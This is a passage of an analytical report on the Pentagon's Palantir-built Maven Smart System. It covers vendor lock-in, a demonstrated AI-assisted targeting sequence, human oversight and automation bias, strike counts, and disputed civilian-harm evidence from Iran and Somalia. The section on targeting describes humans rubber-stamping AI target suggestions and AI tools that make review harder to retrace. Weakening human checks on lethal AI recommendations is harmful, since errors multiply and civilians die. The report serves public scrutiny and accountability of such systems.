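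### Political ties and dependence on Palantir

Virginia Burger, the analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, was "incredibly close to the vice president". She argued that people should consider such ties when asking what drives the Pentagon's decisions. Vincent wrote in August that Palantir has deep ideological and personnel ties to the administration, and called Thiel a longtime ally of Trump.

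Burger did not claim that these ties decided any particular contract, and they cannot easily explain how MSS got started, because the Biden administration awarded both 2024 contracts. Political influence could better explain the later higher ceiling, the order to make MSS a program of record, the $1.5 billion request and the August memo, which all came within 15 months. But the Iran war began in the same period and, by Mazol's account, the number of users doubled, so any administration would probably have bought more licences.

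Georgetown researcher Emelia Probasco thinks MSS is growing "because people like it". Mazol said "everybody wants this", though he has an interest in presenting the programme as a success. The Marines' urgent request is better evidence of demand because it came from a combat formation before Trump returned to office. But its title described a type of platform and did not name Palantir, so the request shows demand for the capability more clearly than for Palantir's product.

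A former senior defense official feared that the Pentagon could be tied to Palantir for a decade. The popularity of MSS, if anything, adds to that risk, because the system will be harder to replace as more people build their work around it. By Stanley's count, it has already displaced as many as ten other systems. He also said he would rather pay for a licence than own software, so that the supplier handles development and the Pentagon gets frequent updates. But if the Pentagon has no replacement when the licence comes up for renewal, it will have little leverage.

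How hard it would be for the Pentagon to replace MSS depends partly on what the government owns. In the October 2026 message, Marine officials described MSS as "government-owned" and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. Stanley had called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product" in March. The two descriptions are compatible if the government owns its data and its particular installation while Palantir owns the underlying software. In that case, the Pentagon could take its data to a competitor but would have to rebuild the tools and procedures its staff use every day.

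Palantir said in 2024 that it would integrate other firms' AI into MSS, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes money for outside developers to build applications on it. The military could then choose among applications, but it would have to move each one built for MSS if it ever replaced Palantir's platform.

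## What does her reporting show about AI-assisted targeting and its oversight?

The fullest public account of how US forces use MSS to strike a target comes from a Palantir conference in March 2026, where Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, explained the process. Palantir posted the video online. DefenseScoop quoted his narration at length that spring, along with a former senior defense official who thought the video gave the public the wrong idea.

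### From detection to strike

Stanley started with a map that combined several data feeds, including satellite images and a flight tracker. He narrowed the possible targets to one car in a car park, according to Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article. "Left click, right click, left click," he said. "Magically, it becomes a detection." NGA uses "detection" for anything its models find, but Stanley seems to have meant an object that a user has selected for action.

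Staff then take the detection through a series of steps on screen. MSS proposes courses of action and suggests which weapon to use. CSIS describes an algorithm that ranks the available forces, which the user can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. In Stanley's example, the best choice was a heavy machine gun on a Stryker armoured vehicle. The user picks an option, orders the strike from the same system and watches the effects through drones or other sensors. Stanley said the sequence used to take hours because people had to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems.

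Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now help with parts of this. A former NGA official told Katrina Manson that they can suggest courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections, and another said they made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS reports that MSS has used Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, so it is unclear which model MSS will use in future. These models also make checking harder, because an analyst can compare a yellow box around a truck with the picture underneath but cannot easily retrace a pattern drawn from thousands of detections.

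In the public account, people validate the labels, select the target, choose among the options and order the strike. But Stanley, as quoted, does not say who these people are, how long they have, or when a lawyer or a specialist in civilian harm looks at the plan. Such checks may well exist. A speaker quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) called targeting a "very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process", and a short demonstration would leave out most of that process.

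It is also unclear how much thought goes into each approval. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a "rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'", according to Kraus's review of Manson's book. Stanley said the military turned to AI because people watching screens for 16 hours "get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted", but people who review AI suggestions all day can get tired too. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost from The Independent, cites a related risk, automation bias, in which people come to trust a computer's answers too readily.

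Palantir can automate more than Stanley showed. In *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan described a Palantir representative's example in which the software sends target data straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, said that a human stays in the loop but that the company can adapt the system to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. If so, how much control humans have depends more on the customer's choices than on technical limits. These conversations covered Palantir's platform in general, including its use by European forces, and do not show what US commanders have chosen.

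### Software that informs and software that commands

In DefenseScoop's April article on Feinberg's memo, a former senior defense official described two uses of MSS. It can inform people by combining intelligence, showing where forces are and suggesting targets for humans to review, or it can become a command-and-control platform from which the military directs operations. The official called these "two fundamentally different things" and said that, as a program of record, MSS could in theory move from the first to the second. Troops might then start "doing targeting off of it", which the official said would be "a big deal".

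MSS already seems to be partly a command platform. In Stanley's demonstration the user ordered a strike from it, and Northern Command told DefenseScoop that it expected the new status to help expand "AI-enabled command-and-control". But the official's distinction combines the question of whether orders pass through the software with the question of whether a person properly reviews each target beforehand. A commander could study a target for a week before sending the order through MSS, or approve a list of AI suggestions in seconds and give the order by radio. The quality of the review matters more for human control than the route of the order. The route can still affect the review, because moving a target between separate systems gave more people a chance to notice a mistake, and MSS removes some of those steps.

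The rules on autonomous weapons that governments are discussing at the United Nations would not cover target-identification systems such as Maven, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept. The UN's definition requires a single system to both select and strike a target, so it excludes platforms that leave final approval to a person, however brief that approval is.

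The official told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's video had immediately concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East. "It isn't," said the official, who called the video an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not describe everything MSS does or how the military uses it. The official thought the administration was missing a chance to explain responsible use of AI to people who were already making assumptions about autonomous weapons.

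The demonstration supports the official's denial, since a person made the choice at each stage. But DefenseScoop does not specify how recently the official had worked with MSS, and the Pentagon has not released enough information for anyone else to check the denial.

The official gave no example of the suspected security flaws, but they could be serious because an intruder who got into a system used for both intelligence and strikes might be able to alter the information behind a target as well as read it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that ordinary design errors can also cause "outsized problems" when machines do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

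### What the strike counts measure

CSIS reports that the US used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before MSS. It does not explain how it arrived at the pre-MSS figure. Harper reported for DefenseScoop that Stanley said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The first day's total was roughly three times that, probably because planners had prepared many of the targets before the war.

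The clearest measure of what MSS does for its users comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. This is good evidence that MSS saves labour, but weaker evidence about decisions in war, because an exercise does not test whether a real building still houses what the database lists.

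A hit on a missile launcher and a hit on an empty shed each add one to a strike count, which doesn't show how often the military was wrong. If strikes rise tenfold and the error rate stays the same, mistakes rise tenfold too. Even if AI halved the error rate, mistakes would still rise fivefold. To judge accuracy, the public would need to know how many targets were what planners believed them to be, and how many civilians the strikes killed or injured. Stanley gave neither figure alongside his total.

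Critics told a September hearing in Washington that AI targeting might outpace human checks, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers can spend longer than that on each target because many people work at once, and they may have reviewed some targets weeks in advance.

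Speed has not brought victory either. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but in late November O'Connor wrote that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Feldstein said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He mainly criticizes the leaders because he does not think targeting systems address whether more strikes will win a war.

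### Evidence on civilian harm

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed to several news outlets that the US was involved, and the outlets blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November, so AI's role remains uncertain.

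An article in Lawfare, published while the investigation was under way, put the toll at 175 or more and argued that the main problem was not AI but a "deeply flawed decision-making process" for selecting targets. That may be right, but MSS could still add to the harm, because faster software can repeat the same flaw in more strikes. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies current practice can speed up this kind of error. In his view, the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI features that help protect civilians.

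The Pentagon has been cutting its capacity for such checks. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

Some people who worked on Maven believe that better AI would save lives. Kraus describes a team member who argued that ten civilians killed by a US drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed Maven. The military did not use Maven in that strike, and nobody can test what would have happened if it had. The general idea is plausible, because software can spot a person tired analysts miss. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rates.

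The best-known attempt to test the claim with data is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published in The Intercept in November 2026. Shabibi used records from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, to compare Somalia in the two years before the military introduced Maven there in December 2017 with the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of alleged strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

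Most of the increase in deaths matches the increase in strikes. At the previous average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths reflect a higher average per strike. The change in the share of harmful strikes is less certain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so a few more or fewer would change the comparison considerably.

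Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Around the same time, his administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased both strikes and deaths without any AI, and The Intercept acknowledges that such factors contributed. There is also no comparison with a similar place where the rules changed but Maven was absent.

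*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the article, explains that no one outside the military knows which strikes involved Maven because that information is classified. Special operators in Somalia at first disconnected the software, so it probably had no role in some of the strikes counted as "after Maven". The data therefore cannot show that Maven caused more deaths, but they support The Intercept's narrower statement that there is no evidence it reduced harm.

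The death counts are disputed too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces had confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair or better. The Intercept's two periods cover only four years but total 104 deaths, so its analysis probably includes weaker reports. According to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025), the research institute New America counted only 6 to 31 civilian deaths from 219 strikes in Trump's first term. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child who died in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. US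 forces have since confirmed five civilian deaths in all.

Palantir answered the 2026 analysis with a general statement that its "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and protecting civilians. In the portion that Bot Mutiny quoted, Palantir did not address the analysis's numbers. The article included no reply from the Pentagon.

Shabibi also describes a case in which civilians may have died after Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The vehicle was near the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly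 detected a vehicle, and the mistake was deciding that the people inside were a threat, which better detection alone would not have prevented.

Officials have occasionally linked particular strikes to Maven. After the US hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify them, according to Airwars. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit civilian sites. A better study would be possible if the military routinely disclosed such links, along with the results of its own reviews.

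### Secrecy and Congress

In 2018 Lisa Hershman, then the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, designated Project Maven as critical infrastructure security information. This barred the release of "program, technical, and infrastructure information" and exempted the project from the Freedom of Information Act, as DefenseScoop reported in 2022. Vincent wrote that it probably contributed to officials' reluctance to talk. She does not specify in the article whether the designation covers everything that has since grown out of the project, including MSS.

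The 11 combatant commands were also reluctant to talk when DefenseScoop asked them about Feinberg's memo:

| Reply | Commands |
|---|---|
| Confirmed receiving the memo | Northern, Transportation, Special Operations, Space |
| Gave no substantive answer | Indo-Pacific, Southern |
| Referred questions to the Pentagon | Central, European, Africa, Strategic, Cyber |

Space Command also referred its remaining questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operations security. Central Command, which was fighting Iran, was among the commands that gave no answer of their own. The replies show how little the military would discuss, even about a change of management. Because the questions were administrative, the replies are not evidence that the commands were hiding problems with targeting.

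There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. An enemy who knew which objects the models recognise, or when they fail, could hide equipment better. A list of data sources might expose the sensors behind them. The former senior defense official accepted that "there’s always an OPSEC consideration", but pointed out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was posting videos of strikes on Iran. The official argued that the department would not be showing every day how many targets it had hit if it were so worried.

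That reply does not prove that any particular refusal was wrong, because a video of an explosion may reveal little about the software. It is more persuasive about basic rules, since the Pentagon could explain who must approve a target or how it investigates mistakes without describing a sensor or an algorithm. DefenseScoop also reported that experts increasingly accuse Pentagon leaders of overusing OPSEC in ways that limit public accountability.

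Much of the sharpest criticism in the April articles is anonymous. The warning about command and control, the doubts about security and the criticism of Stanley's video all came from "a former senior defense official". Readers cannot tell whether this was one person or several, so the use of the same description in two articles is not independent confirmation. They can check the criticism of the video by watching it, but they cannot check the doubts about security.

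Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher, criticised the programme more mildly, and under her own name. She called MSS "a great potential tool" that comes with "some really gnarly questions", and thought it was moving into areas where Congress would want more oversight. DefenseScoop did not quote her saying what those questions were. Lawmakers can hear classified evidence in closed sessions, so OPSEC is a weaker reason to withhold error rates and strike reviews from them than from the public. They also have some leverage while the Pentagon waits for them to approve its budget request for MSS.
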